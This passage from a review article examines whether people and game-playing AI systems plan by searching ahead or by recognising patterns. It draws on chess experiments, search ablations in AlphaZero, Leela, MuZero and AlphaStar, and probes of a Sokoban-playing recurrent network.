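In the older games, the difference was statistically significant for blunders per move but not for blunders per game. In the newer games, it was significant by both measures. The blunder count also depends on the program used, since the newer one found more blunders in the same games. Jeremic and colleagues think rapid play improved because the World Chess Federation shortened the time limits of most tournaments from 2000, so grandmasters got used to playing faster. If that is right, how much worse people play with less thinking time depends partly on how much they have practiced at that speed.

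### When more thought should help

Players usually decide how long to spend on a move, and hard positions tend to take longer. This makes fast and slow moves difficult to compare, because a player's slow moves could be worse than the fast ones even if thinking longer always helped. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) uses professional chess to study decisions in which people choose how long to think.

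One solution is to work out in advance where thinking ought to help. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, did this for more than 12 million online games. They used the chess program Stockfish to find the best move in a position after a very shallow search (depth 1) and again after a deep one (depth 15). The benefit of thinking is then

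ΔU = U(deep choice) − U(shallow choice)

where U is the estimated chance of winning after each move, according to the deep search. If both searches choose the same move, ΔU is zero and further thought is wasted. Players spent more time where ΔU was larger, and this tendency was greater among stronger players.

This result is hard to explain if players never search. But players first have to sense that a position deserves thought, and they could do that through recognition. Stronger players may be better at search, at recognizing when to search, or at both.

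Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, kept the position the same while time varied, using two positions that had each come up more than 12,000 times on the website Lichess. In one, ΔU was zero. In the other, the shallow search chose a bishop move, while the deep search found a queen move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. The games ranged from one minute per player to fifteen minutes plus ten seconds per move.

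More time led to better moves only in the second position, and only up to a point. Weaker players improved a great deal, while stronger players already chose well in the fastest games. This is better evidence of search than a general decline under time pressure would be, because carelessness or stress should harm play in both positions. But the comparison covers only two positions, and players choose their own time limits, so the fast and slow groups may differ in other ways. Kuperwajs and colleagues left out the first 30 half-moves to avoid memorized openings, but a position that thousands of players reach after that point may well come from a popular opening, and some of them may have known the best move.

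### Does search need patterns?

Holding, who had disputed the number of chunks that masters know, thought chunking theory paid too little attention to search. According to Holding's alternative, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), players choose moves by searching ahead and evaluating what they find. In this theory, general knowledge guides both, and players don't need a store of particular arrangements of pieces.

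Holding argued that most chunks consist of pawns, which suggest few moves, and that most are too small to be useful. He also objected that recognizing the position on the board can't explain how players analyze positions several moves ahead. A 1982 experiment by Holding and Robert Reynolds seemed to support this view. Players from novices to experts saw random positions for a few seconds, and their recall of the pieces was unrelated to their skill. But when they looked for the best move in the same positions, the stronger players searched more effectively. The experiment was well designed because random positions contain few familiar patterns but still let players search for a move.

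Gobet and Simon answered in *Pattern recognition makes search possible* that players recognize patterns throughout a search, so a memory test on the first position misses most of the recognition. A random board may become familiar after a few moves. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test. If stronger players do better in unfamiliar positions, a defender can always say that they met familiar patterns later in the search. To support this, the defender would have to show that such patterns appeared in the lines those players examined.

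Gobet and Simon cite better evidence from Pertti Saariluoma, who gave players positions with both a familiar checkmate and a shorter, unusual one. The players tended to choose the familiar checkmate. A player who searched all lines one move deeper at a time would have found the shorter one first.

Critics find Holding's SEEK theory too vague to predict much. Holding suggested that masters play well at speed because they quickly identify a goal and search around it, but he never explained how they identify the goal. Gobet's SEARCH model is more specific. With 150,000 chunks, roughly a grandmaster's level, 62% of the moves in its search come from templates, 23% from chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. In this model, patterns can make a search deeper or shallower. They bring moves to mind automatically, which helps a player search further, but they also provide good judgments of a position,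 which can make further search unnecessary. So the depth of a player's search doesn't show how much the player relied on patterns.

### Fitting a search model to people's moves

If a theory of search is specific enough to run as a program, researchers can compare the program's moves with a person's. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a game that was new to their players so that none of them had years of stored patterns. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row in any direction wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to memorize individually.

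Their model scores a position by counting patterns, such as two or three pieces in a row with room to complete four:

V(s) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, self) − Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s, opponent)

Here φᵢ measures how far each player has feature i in position s, and the weight wᵢ is the feature's importance. One of the features is closeness to the center of the board. The model adds some random noise to every score, and chooses a move as follows:

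1. It ignores some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention. The chance of ignoring each one is the feature drop rate.
2. It finds the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides according to the search so far. At the end of that sequence, it adds every legal next move and scores the resulting positions.
3. It prunes, or discards, any of these moves that score much worse than the best one.
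4. It uses minimax to update the scores of the earlier moves.
5. It then either stops, with a fixed probability, or goes back to step 2. When it stops, it plays the move with the highest score.

This procedure is called best-first search. Suppose Black has two candidate moves, scored 2.3 and 1.8. The model follows the first and finds three White replies, with scores of 0.3, 4.8 and 5.2 for Black. White would choose the reply worth 0.3, so the first candidate's score drops from 2.3 to 0.3, and the model turns to the second.

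The model has ten adjustable numbers, including the weights, the pruning threshold, the stopping probability and the feature drop rate. Van Opheusden and colleagues fitted these separately for each of 40 people, using part of that person's games, and tested the model on the rest. It predicted 40.8% of the moves. Random guessing would predict about 3% on an empty board and 6% on a half-full one.

A search model's success at predicting people's moves doesn't by itself show that people search, so researchers compared the model with 22 alternatives. One alternative had no search tree and chose the move that led to the best-scoring position. It predicted people's moves less well than the full model, as did versions without lapses of attention. The versions with and without search disagreed most in positions that require long calculation. In one such position, the version without search chose a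 losing move, while the full model found a draw that depended on a forced sequence of ten moves.

They then checked the model against measurements they hadn't used to fit it. The size of the model's search on each move predicted how long people took, with an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate eye-tracking experiment with ten players, the squares the model visited correlated with the squares people looked at (0.54). People also looked at squares that came up as late as the seventh move of the model's principal variation. The response times alone are weak evidence, since hard positions could slow down a player who was only weighing patterns. The eye movements are harder to explain without search, although important squares also tend to be part of important patterns.

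### What improved with practice

Van Opheusden and colleagues had thirty people play against computer opponents over five sessions and fitted a search model to each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the average length of the model's principal variation, the sequence of moves it rates best for both sides. Depth rose by about one half-move (a single turn by one player) over the five sessions, even though people played slightly faster in the later ones.

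The players' strength rose by 90 Elo points, enough to score roughly 63% against their earlier selves. These ratings aren't comparable with chess ratings. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 points of the gain to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. Changes in the feature weights lowered the players' rating by about 7 points. So the players seem to have improved by looking further ahead and overlooking less, while their judgment of what each pattern was worth didn't improve.

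But the researchers inferred this depth from the model and didn't observe it directly. For most people the estimate was between four and six half-moves, more than the players themselves reported and more than earlier studies had found. Van Opheusden and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Random noise accumulates along each line of moves, so the later moves are only loose plans. The model also stops at random and often continues after the choice is settled, whereas people tend to stop when more thought wouldn't help. With a better stopping rule, the model's depth estimates fell but still increased with practice.

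A more serious problem is that a player might learn a pattern that isn't in the model. Suppose one piece completes two separate threes in a row, each with an empty square at the end. The opponent can block only one, so the player wins on the next turn. An experienced player may recognize this fork at a glance, but a model that lacks the pattern has to search three half-moves to find the win, so the player's recognition will be measured as planning. Van Opheusden and colleagues added several features, including some patterns of three pieces, and the link between depth and playing strength held in every version, but they acknowledge that they can't rule out other hidden features.

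In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. Planning depth increased with the time limit, as it should if it measures how much people compute, but playing strength didn't improve. In the model, people with more time also overlooked more patterns, which canceled the benefit of deeper search. It isn't obvious why extra time would make people less attentive, so this explanation needs a separate test. Still, the experiment weakens the argument from Kasparov's matches. If depth can change without a change in strength, steady results under time pressure don't show that search was unimportant.

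The finding about patterns is less clear-cut in data from a mobile game, where van Opheusden and colleagues analyzed 1,000 users who had each played at least 100 games. Like the laboratory players, these users planned more deeply and overlooked less as they gained experience, but their feature weights also improved. They had started with worse weights than the laboratory players, so they had more to learn. Knowing useful patterns probably helps experts much more in chess or Go, where those patterns are less obvious, as van Opheusden and colleagues also expect.

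Practice also improved memory for patterns. In a recall test, 19 trained players and 19 novices looked at positions for ten seconds and then rebuilt them. On one board, 84% of the trained players correctly reproduced a three-in-a-row, compared with 42% of the novices. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that trained players can look further ahead because they see relevant patterns more clearly and so can evaluate more positions per second. This is close to Gobet and Simon's view that recognition makes search possible.

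In *Searching for answers*, a commentary on the experiments, Gobet and Waters (2023) accept that players searched more deeply as they improved, and describe the game as relatively simple. This limits how far the result applies to chess, because five sessions are enough to learn the value of a three-in-a-row but not to build up tens of thousands of chunks.

### Rare transitions in the two-step task

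The two-step task tries to separate planners from non-planners by their choices alone. The player first chooses between two actions, L and R. L usually leads to state X and R to state Y, but in a rare transition L leads to Y or R leads to X. In the standard version, the player then makes a second choice, which may earn a small sum of money.

Suppose the usual transition happens 70% of the time, and the player currently values both states at 0.5. The player picks L, lands in Y through a rare transition, and wins. The value of Y rises to 0.7. A planner now works out the value of each action:

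L: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.56

R: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.64

So the planner switches to R. A simple model-free learner registers only that a reward followed L, and picks L again. After a usual transition, both would repeat a rewarded action, so researchers can distinguish them only by their choices after rare transitions.

| What happened after the first action | Simple model-free learner | Planner |
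|---|---|---|
| Usual transition, reward | Repeats | Repeats |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeats | Switches |
| Usual transition, no reward | Switches | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switches | Repeats |

According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, the researchers who introduced the task concluded that people use a mixture of model-based and model-free learning.

An agent with learned habits, like the one Akam, Costa and Dayan simulated, can produce the planner's column with just four rules: after a reward in X choose L, after a reward in Y choose R, after no reward in X choose R, and after no reward in Y choose L.

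A planner can also produce the model-free pattern of choices. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe an argument that apparently model-free choices may come from people who plan with wrong assumptions about the task. Suppose a player believes that the connections sometimes change, and takes a rare transition from L to Y as a sign that L now leads to Y. This player chooses L again to return to Y if it brought a reward, and switches to R to avoid Y if it didn't. The simple model-free learner makes the same choices, but this player worked out the consequences each time.

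The timing of planning is also uncertain. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, people sometimes plan when they receive a reward or while they rest between trials, not only at the moment of choice. Someone who works out the next move right after a reward can remember it when the next trial begins, and their choices would look the same as those of someone who planned on the spot.

### Designing a test for an unobserved process

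These problems can arise with any agent whose inner process is hidden. Before testing one, researchers can build the best imitator they can think of, give it as much practice as the real agent has had, and run it through the same analysis. If an imitator made of four rules passes, they need to change the test before collecting data. They can also run planners with mistaken beliefs through the analysis to see whether the test fails to identify them as planners.

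It also helps to choose some situations where looking ahead changes the best action and others where it doesn't. If reducing the agent's computation harms its play equally in both, the harm probably has little to do with planning. Researchers should state beforehand how large a difference each explanation predicts, which neither side did in the argument over grandmasters' blunders. They should also check what the agent believes about the rules, for instance by asking it to predict where an action will lead. Otherwise they may mistake a wrong belief for a failure to plan.

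Researchers can test whether the agent plans at the moment of choice by holding back a crucial fact until then. In the two-step task, they could announce just before a choice that L and R have swapped their usual destinations. If the last trial brought a reward in Y, a planner would choose L, while a player who followed the four rules, or had decided right after that reward, would still choose R. The test would not work if the agent had practiced with such announcements, because it could handle them with four more rules.

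## What happens when search, stored strategies or thinking time are removed

Researchers can delete the search from a game-playing program without changing anything else. They can't do this to a grandmaster, so psychologists can only cut thinking time and hope that this harms search more than recognition of stored patterns.

Computer scientists call this ablation: removing a component to find out what it contributed. They take a finished program, remove its search or its opening library, and have it play the same opponents again under the same conditions. The loss in Elo rating shows how much the missing part was worth to that program. A player rated D points below an opponent should score

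E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

so a program that loses 100 points should score 36% against its intact version, and one that loses 400 points should score 9%.

### Go and chess programs without their search

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in 2017 by playing millions of games against itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, reports a tournament that included two versions of the program. The full version searched for five seconds per move and had an Elo rating of 5,185. The other version did no search, played whichever move the network rated most probable, and had a rating of 3,055. Under the Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The formula is unreliable over such a large gap, but the network would hardly ever win.

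The network was still strong without search, rating only 89 Elo points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that used search to beat the European champion in 2015.

The network was this strong partly because of how it learned. In every position of its training games, the program ran a search of many simulations. Training then adjusted the network to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the network's forecast of the result, z is the actual result, p is the network's move probabilities, and π is the move probabilities produced by the search. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The middle term trains p to match π, so the network kept what it had learned from search when Silver and colleagues removed search from play. The 2,130-point drop therefore measures the value of searching during the game, but not what search contributed during training.

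*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) made the same comparison in chess, using a 2020 version of AlphaZero and T82, then the largest network Leela Chess Zero officially supported. It also tested each program on 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Program | How it chooses a move | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Policy network only | 1,777 | 56.1% |
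| AlphaZero | Value network only | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero | Search, 400 simulations | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela | Policy network only | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela | Value network only | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela | Search, 400 simulations | 2,858 | 99.6% |

Without search, AlphaZero's policy network lost 693 points and Leela's lost 566. Leela's 400 simulations took about a tenth of a second, so a longer search would probably have widened the gap. The "value network only" versions still search one half-move deep, because they try every legal move, estimate the value of each resulting position and pick the best.

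Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, got a similar rating, 2,268, for Leela's policy network. (Ruoss's team describes T82 as a convolutional network, but Sandmann and colleagues identify it as the transformer that Jenner and colleagues studied.) Like AlphaGo Zero's network, Leela's learned from search, and its training targets were the shares of simulations that the search had used on each move.

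The rating also depends heavily on how the program turns the network's probabilities into a move. It was 2,268 when the program always played the most probable move, but fell to 1,367 when Sandmann and colleagues had it draw moves at random according to their probabilities. This 901-point drop is larger than the one from removing Leela's search.

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) replayed AlphaZero's games without search and found that its play became considerably weaker. But the version without search sampled its moves from the policy network, so some of the loss may have come from the sampling. The paper also compared AlphaZero with another agent, VISA-VIS. Both played optimally with search, but VISA-VIS had a much stronger policy network without it. Removing search can therefore weaken two agents by very different amounts at the same game, depending on what their networks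 have learned.

### Search during training and search during play

MuZero, unlike AlphaZero, learns its own model of the game. It uses search to produce the targets that its policy network learns from, to choose moves in training games, and to choose moves after training. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, separated these roles by training versions of MuZero that used search for only some of them.

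The experiments covered eight tasks: Sokoban, Go, three video games and three tasks that involved controlling simulated bodies, such as Acrobot, a jointed pendulum that the agent has to swing upright. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In the results below, 0 is the score of an untrained network and 100 is the score of full MuZero. None of the versions shown used search after training.

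| Task | Search only for learning targets | Search only to choose training moves | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9×9 board) | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 |
| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 |
| Median | 68.5 | 66.7 | 90.3 |

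A version of MuZero that never looked more than one step ahead had a median score of 46.7. Searching throughout training raised the median to 90.3, and searching during play as well added only about ten more points. Go and Acrobot were exceptions. On the small Go board, MuZero won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, when it searched during play, and only 40% when it didn't.

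In Sokoban, full MuZero solved 97% of the puzzles, and the agent still solved 85% without search during play. But the version that used search only to choose its training moves, and learned from one-step targets, solved none. The network evidently needed to learn from the results of search, and by the end of training it had learned most of what search provided. Removing search only during play could therefore understate how much Sokoban depends on planning.

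When Hamrick and colleagues limited the searches used in training to two steps, the networks still did reasonably well, even in Go and Sokoban, though deeper searches helped in both.

### Reducing search instead of removing it

Researchers can also reduce search gradually, which is the closest equivalent to cutting a person's thinking time. *AlphaDDA* (2021) varied the number of simulations per move in AlphaZero programs for smaller games. In Connect4, the program's rating climbed quickly between 5 and 20 simulations and hardly changed after 40. In Othello, it leveled off at about 200 simulations. Networks that can run extra internal steps and language models with adjustable reasoning effort allow similar tests.

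A curve like this is more informative than a single comparison. Someone who only cut a Connect4 program from 400 simulations to 200 would find almost no loss and could wrongly conclude that search didn't matter.

The same caution applies to AlphaZero's results with reduced thinking time. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues) reports that AlphaZero won a chess match against Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. In shogi (Japanese chess), it won 46% of its games against the champion program Elmo with a hundredth of the time. But AlphaZero examines about 60,000 positions per second, and a tenth of the normal time was still more than a second per move, so it searched tens of thousands of positions before each move in the chess match. The result is good evidence that AlphaZero chooses well which positions to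 examine, but it doesn't show how the program would play without examining any.

More search can also lower scores. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents up to 625 simulations per move, well beyond what they had trained with, and the median score fell by 4.7 points. Small errors in the learned model may have built up along the longer lines of play. When they replaced MuZero's usual search with a breadth-first search, scores collapsed even when the search used a perfect simulator of the game, so errors in the model couldn't be the whole explanation.

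When an agent plays worse with an added breadth-first search, its value estimates are probably the cause. In training, the agent rarely tried moves that its policy considered bad, so it never learned to judge the positions they led to. A breadth-first search looks at all those moves and sometimes finds one that the agent greatly overrates. The agent can therefore play worse because the search doesn't suit its network, so the worse play doesn't show that planning is useless in the game.

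### A network trained on Stockfish's answers

Ruoss and colleagues tried to put as much of a search engine as possible into a network that would then play without searching:

1. They downloaded 10 million games from Lichess and extracted about 530 million different positions.
2. For each legal move in each position, Stockfish 16 searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated how good the move was. This produced 15.3 billion labels and would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.
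3. They converted Stockfish's scores, measured in hundredths of a pawn, into chances of winning: win% = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × score)). An advantage of one pawn, a score of 100, becomes 59%.
4. They divided the range from 0 to 100% into 128 equal bins and trained the network to predict the right bin for a given position and move. For the one-pawn advantage, that is the 76th bin.

The largest network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 16 layers and 270 million parameters. To choose a move, the program uses the network to evaluate each legal move separately, then plays the one with the highest expected value. The network's training data includes Stockfish's final scores but not the lines of play Stockfish examined to reach them.

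This network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, almost as many as AlphaZero with search. Its tournament rating was 2,299, about the same as that of Leela's policy network. Stockfish, whose search produced the labels the network learned from, was rated 2,711, about 400 points higher, with the same time limit it had for labeling.

Memorized positions can't explain much of the network's performance. About 14.7% of the positions in the ordinary test set also appeared in training, mostly from early in the game. Ruoss and colleagues left them in because removing them would have made the test set atypical. Only 1.33% of the puzzle starting positions, or about 133 of 10,000, appeared in training, yet the network solved about 9,540 puzzles. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that this rules out memorization, but it only rules out a memorized table of whole positions. The network could still be using a library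 of memorized patterns.

A smaller network, with 9 million parameters, also played Chess960, which shuffles the pieces on each player's back row so that memorized openings are of little use. The network's rating fell from 2,054 in ordinary chess to 1,539. Lichess rates Chess960 separately, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a fall of about 500 points suggests that much of the network's knowledge depended on familiar positions.

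The large network receives only the current position as input, so it can't detect when a position is about to occur for the third time, which would let a player claim a draw. It can also fail to finish a won game. Stockfish's labels gave every forced checkmate the same value, 100%, so the network may rate mate in three and mate in five equally. It might start one winning line, switch to another on the next move, and never complete either.

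Ruoss and colleagues dealt with the second problem by using search in some positions. When the network gave each of its top five moves a better than 99% chance of winning and Stockfish agreed, the program played Stockfish's choice among them. This affects only positions that are already won, so it probably makes little difference to the main result, but the player wasn't entirely searchless. In most of the games it lost to other programs, the cause was a single tactical mistake, as one would expect from a player that doesn't calculate ahead to check its moves.

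### The argument over "grandmaster level"

In blitz games against people on Lichess, the network reached a rating of 2,895, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. Against bots, it reached only 2,299. They suggest that people resign lost positions, while bots play on and sometimes avoid losing. Bots may also punish tactical mistakes more severely, and the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may not be comparable.

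An online post, *Skepticism About DeepMind's "Grandmaster-Level" Chess Without Search*, questioned the label. A grandmaster needs a rating of 2,500 from the International Chess Federation, and Lichess ratings run higher, perhaps by 200 to 300 points. The network's rating against people came from only about 150 games. People have to seek out a bot to play it, so its opponents may not have been typical players. The team recruited strong players to comment on the network's games but didn't report any matches against them.

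Members of the team replied that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6–0 in blitz and lost only two of 365 games against people. They added that many low-rated opponents were much stronger players using second accounts. The post was corrected in response.

The two losses in 365 games are hard to interpret without knowing how strong the opponents were. The 6–0 result is better evidence, because a player equal to the grandmaster would win all six games at most once in 64 matches. But the team said it had played several grandmasters and beaten some of them, so this may have been one of its better results.

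One reader of the post raised a more important qualification, that the rating is for blitz. The rating therefore compares a network that doesn't search with people who have little time to search. Grandmasters would play better at tournament speed, but the network wouldn't, because it does the same computation however much time it has.

### Search outside the network and search inside it

Removing a search program removes the loop that runs the network on many positions, but the network still performs a long series of calculations in every forward pass. One layer could represent a candidate move, a later layer the opponent's likely reply, and a layer after that the answer to the reply. Training could produce this without anyone programming it, because training favors anything that brings the network's predictions closer to Stockfish's, and looking ahead internally might do that. A large stock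 of patterns might do it too, and either kind of network would keep its strength without the external search.

Ruoss and colleagues provide some indirect evidence by varying the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same. If a network calculates step by step, more layers should allow more steps. Networks with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 54.7%, 40.5%, 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of a set of puzzles. Deeper networks mostly did better up to 16 layers, which fits step-by-step calculation. But extra layers also help a network recognize complicated patterns, and the dip at four layers suggests that the results are noisy. Better evidence has to come from the activations, where Jenner and colleagues found signs of look-ahead in Leela.

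### Withholding human strategies from AlphaStar

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the war game StarCraft II, learned from something close to a strategy library. Players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. They memorize build orders, the sequences in which to make buildings and units, much as chess players memorize openings.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues first trained a network to imitate people in 971,000 recorded games (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, 2019). They summarized each player's strategy in a statistic called z, which listed the first 20 buildings and units the player made and recorded what else they made during the game. The network usually received z as an extra input, so it learned how people act when they follow a given strategy.

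The agent then improved by playing against versions of itself. In some of these games it received a z from a human game and earned extra reward for following it. This reward depended partly on the edit distance between its build order and the human's, the number of changes needed to turn one into the other. Training also penalized the agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitating network.

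Vinyals and colleagues trained versions with less human data to measure what that data contributed, using one map and one of the game's three factions.

| Use of human data | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no self-play | 936 |
| Self-play starting from the imitating network | 1,020 |
| The same, plus the penalty for moving away from it | 1,400 |
| The same, plus the strategy statistic z | 1,540 |

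On this scale, a bot that never acts has a rating of 0 and the game's own "very easy" bot has 418. Without human data, the agent would therefore lose most of its games to the very easy bot. Vinyals and colleagues explain that new strategies are hard to find by trial and error. An agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse when it first tries building aircraft, and it must take thousands of correct steps before the change improves its results.

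These numbers show that human strategies were crucial for learning, but not that the finished agent was following a stored build order. When AlphaStar played ranked games online and finished above 99.8% of human players, it received no z, so whatever it had kept of the human strategies was in its weights. It had no explicit search either, so removing outside components can't show how it chose its moves. A more direct test would be to give the finished agent a build order that the opponent's army is sure to defeat and see whether it departs from it.

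### Opening books

Many chess engines have an opening book, which lists good moves for common early positions. As long as the game stays in the book, the engine can play without searching. Silver and colleagues tested AlphaZero, which had no book, against a version of Stockfish with a strong one. AlphaZero won by a large margin.

This doesn't measure how much the book helped Stockfish, because AlphaZero also had to randomize its early moves slightly to keep the same games from recurring, and it lost some extra games as a result. AlphaZero also had opening knowledge. In training it rediscovered many common human openings and played them often, so its network probably contained something like a book.

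Opening books also show how an ablation can underestimate a component. If an engine's search would find most of the moves in its book anyway, removing the book weakens its play only slightly. Removing the search doesn't weaken its opening play, because the engine can still use the book. Only removing both would show how much the engine depends on having at least one of them.

### What a large or small drop can mean

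A large drop in playing strength is easier to interpret. AlphaGo Zero lost 2,130 Elo points without search, so much of its strength depended on search. The result doesn't rule out a strong Go player that works without search, because AlphaGo Zero's network was trained to guide a search and only had to be good enough for the search to correct its mistakes.

If removing search during play lowers the score only slightly, the task may need little planning. This seems true of Hero, where MuZero did as well without search in play and got its best score after learning from one-step targets. Alternatively, the network may have learned the planning during training, as in Sokoban. Researchers can tell these cases apart by also removing search from training.

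The tests may also have been too familiar. Hamrick and colleagues checked this in Minipacman by training agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and testing them on new ones. With MuZero's learned model, search helped only slightly, and too many simulations made performance worse. With a perfect simulator, search helped somewhat more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but they still scored far below agents trained on the test mazes. The search relied on the network's policy and value estimates, which were poor in unfamiliar mazes. So even in new situations, a small loss when search is removed doesn't show that the network was planning by itself, because the search may not have contributed much.

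## Plans found inside a network that plays Sokoban

An agent with no separate search program is a good place to look for planning inside a network, because any looking ahead must happen in the network itself. Researchers have closely studied one such agent that plays Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle from the MuZero experiments. Each level has four boxes and four targets. The player pushes a box one square by walking into it, but can't pull a box, push two at once, or push one into a wall.

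These rules make many mistakes permanent. A box in a corner stays there, because the player would have to stand inside a wall to push it out. A box in a narrow passage can cut the player off from everything behind it. Sokoban is also hard for computers in general. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that it is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as NP-complete problems.

The training rewards can also encourage short-sighted moves. The agent gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 for pushing it off again, gains 10 for finishing the level, and loses a small amount for every step. Pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target earns a point immediately, even if the box then blocks the way to the other targets.

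### An agent with no model of the game

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) tested whether a general-purpose network could learn to plan from rewards alone in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*. Their network receives a picture of the board, and its core is a stack of three layers that are both convolutional and recurrent. A convolutional layer combines the numbers stored at each square with those of the neighboring squares, using the same small set of weights, called a kernel, at every square. A recurrent layer keeps its numbers from one step to the next, which gives the network a memory. Each layer stores 32 numbers per square, one in each of 32 grids, called channels, that have the same layout as the board.

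Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, for a total of nine layers of computation. Each run is called a tick. A final stage then produces a probability for each action and a value estimate. Guez and colleagues call the design a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. The network has no built-in rules of Sokoban, method for predicting the next position, or search procedure.

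The network trained on up to 900,000 computer-generated levels. To get harder ones, the team generated more levels and kept those that a small trained network failed ten times in a row, which they called medium. Medium levels that a stronger network also failed ten times became the hard set.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of new ordinary levels. A large network without memory solved 96%, and an agent built to simulate future positions solved 84%. The DRC was trained only on levels with four boxes, but its performance fell by just 3.5% on levels with seven, compared with 18.5% for a version with one layer and one tick. Explicit search still did better on the hard levels. A nine-layer variant of the DRC solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in ten hours.

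Guez and colleagues chose to judge planning by behavior. They expected a planner to handle new situations, learn from fairly few examples and do better with more time to think. An agent that relied on memorized patterns could pass the first two tests, but it's harder to see why more time would help it.

### Extra time before the first move

To test whether extra computing time helps, Guez and colleagues made trained agents stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. The network kept computing during these steps but received no new information. It then solved about 5% more of the medium levels. A simpler recurrent network, whose memory wasn't arranged like the board, didn't improve.

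Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the DRC for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. Six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate on medium levels by 4.7%, and the gain shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. Levels that needed more thinking steps tended to have longer solutions. In levels that the agent solved only with thinking steps, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early without them, a mistake that the rewards encourage.

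The agent also gets extra time to compute on its own. It sometimes walks in a loop and returns to where it started without touching a box, even though every step lowers its score. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such loops in medium levels and argue that most of them give the network time to compute. Most loops start within the first five steps of a level, and giving the network six thinking steps eliminated about 75% of these early ones. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the same number of steps instead of looping, it followed its original path for at least 30 steps afterward in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the network with a "wait" action that carried a smaller penalty than walking. Waiting replaced many of the looping steps, while the total time spent looping or waiting stayed about the same.

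An agent that looked up its answer in one step would not benefit from the delay. But these results don't show what the network computes during that time. Its memory starts out empty, and a network that recognized patterns gradually, over several ticks, might also play better after a delay.

### Reading a plan with probes

To find out what the network computes, Bush and colleagues trained their own DRC, which solved 97.3% of new ordinary levels, and read its activations with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a given piece of information from a network's activations. Theirs calculates a score for each possible answer k:

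lₖ = wₖ · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square, and wₖ is a list of 32 weights for answer k. The probe multiplies the two lists term by term, adds the results and picks the answer with the highest score. The probe has five possible answers and therefore only 160 weights, too few to work out a Sokoban solution by itself.

The probes test for two concepts: the direction from which the agent will next enter a square, and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Each can be up, down, left, right or never. The right answers depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers let it play each level to the end and then labeled every earlier position. They trained the probes on about 107,000 positions from 3,000 levels and tested them on about 26,000 positions from 1,000 other levels.

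The right answer for most squares is "never", so a probe that always gave that answer would be right most of the time and tell us nothing. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by macro F1. For each answer, precision P is the share of the probe's uses of that answer that were correct, and recall R is the share of the true cases that it found. These combine into

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

and macro F1 is the plain average over the five answers. A rare answer such as "left" counts as much as "never".

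They also trained baseline probes on only the raw board. If these did as well as the probes trained on the network, the answers would be easy to work out from the board, and finding them in the network would mean little. The table gives macro F1 scores, averaged from the published scores for each answer.

| What the probe reads | Direction the agent enters from | Direction a box leaves in |
|---|---|---|
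| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 squares | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Layer 1, one square | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Layer 2, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Layer 3, one square | 0.85 | 0.87 |

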